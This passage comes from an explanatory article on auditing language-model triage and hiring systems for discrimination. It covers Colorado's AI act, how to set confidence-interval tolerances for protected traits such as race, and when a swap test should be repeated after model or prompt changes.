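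The hospital in the triage example would be exempt from most of these duties, because the act excludes health-care providers that operate from within Colorado and are covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA. The exemption doesn't apply to employment decisions or to the section on liability for discrimination. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the state adopted its detailed rules in November. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after the court rules on a motion that the AI company xAI may file against it.

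Voluntary frameworks leave a similar gap. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST and the medical reporting guideline TRIPOD-LLM call for trustworthy and accountable systems, but don't yet provide a way to assess the actions of clinical agents.

### Zero tolerance for protected traits

For race, religion and other protected traits, any tolerance above zero may seem wrong. The law doesn't allow an employer a small quota of discriminatory rejections. A hospital that writes down a tolerance of 0.5 points for race appears to allow itself to downgrade up to 250 patients a year because of their race.

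However, no finite test can show that an effect is exactly zero. Even zero flips in 1,000 pairs would be compatible with about 150 changed decisions in 50,000 visits. A rule requiring proof of zero effect would exclude every system, including one with no effect. It would also exclude human staff, whose decisions nobody can test more precisely.

The conflict is smaller if the hospital separates an effect it has detected from one that it can't rule out. For a protected trait, the system should meet two conditions:

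- The whole confidence interval lies inside the tolerance.
- The signed test finds no significant effect.

The invented result of −0.3 points, with an interval from −0.45 to −0.15, would be acceptable for the daughter's name because the interval is within 0.5 points of zero. It would not be acceptable for the patient's race because the interval excludes zero, which is evidence of a real effect. The result of −0.1 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.2, would pass for both. For race, the tolerance only limits how large an undetected effect might be.

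Requiring both conditions prevents a hospital from passing with a very small test, since the interval would be too wide. The hospital could still gain an advantage by stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough, so it should fix the number of pairs in advance. If it tests many protected traits, repeating any significant result on new notes would usually expose a false alarm, and is safer than ignoring it.

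The hospital can sometimes avoid the problem by withholding the trait from the model. This doesn't work for age or sex in triage, where the information can be medically necessary. Even when the trait is withheld, other details in the note may reveal it.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one model, with one set of instructions and settings, on one kind of input. The following changes should therefore trigger a new test:

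- a new model version, or a move to another company's servers
- any change to the system prompt, temperature or output format
- new material in the context, such as stored memories or retrieved documents
- a change in the patients or applicants, or in the form that staff fill in
- a complaint or an unexplained shift in the decisions
- a new use for the output, such as ordering tests automatically from the triage level

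The list should also include changes intended to improve fairness, because the fairness instruction in Young and Matthews' triage study biased GPT-4.1 Nano's decisions against men.

Users of a commercial model may not know when it has changed. Colorado's law will require developers to notify users of "material updates", meaning changes likely to materially affect the system's outputs or its intended use. Routine maintenance and bug fixes don't count unless they have such an effect. The developer makes the initial decision about which updates qualify, and an update that leaves overall accuracy the same could still change how a name affects the outputs. A hospital exempt from the law may also have no right to the notice. It should therefore ask for a contract that gives it advance notice of every version change and the option to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

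The hospital can look for unannounced changes by running a fixed set of a few hundred notes every week. If the floor or the share of notes marked urgent shifts by more than chance would explain, the hospital should repeat the full swap test. The weekly check is too small to detect a half-point change in the effect of a name, so the hospital also needs to run the full test on a regular schedule. Local Law 144 requires a bias audit no more than a year old, and a yearly test is a reasonable minimum for triage as well.
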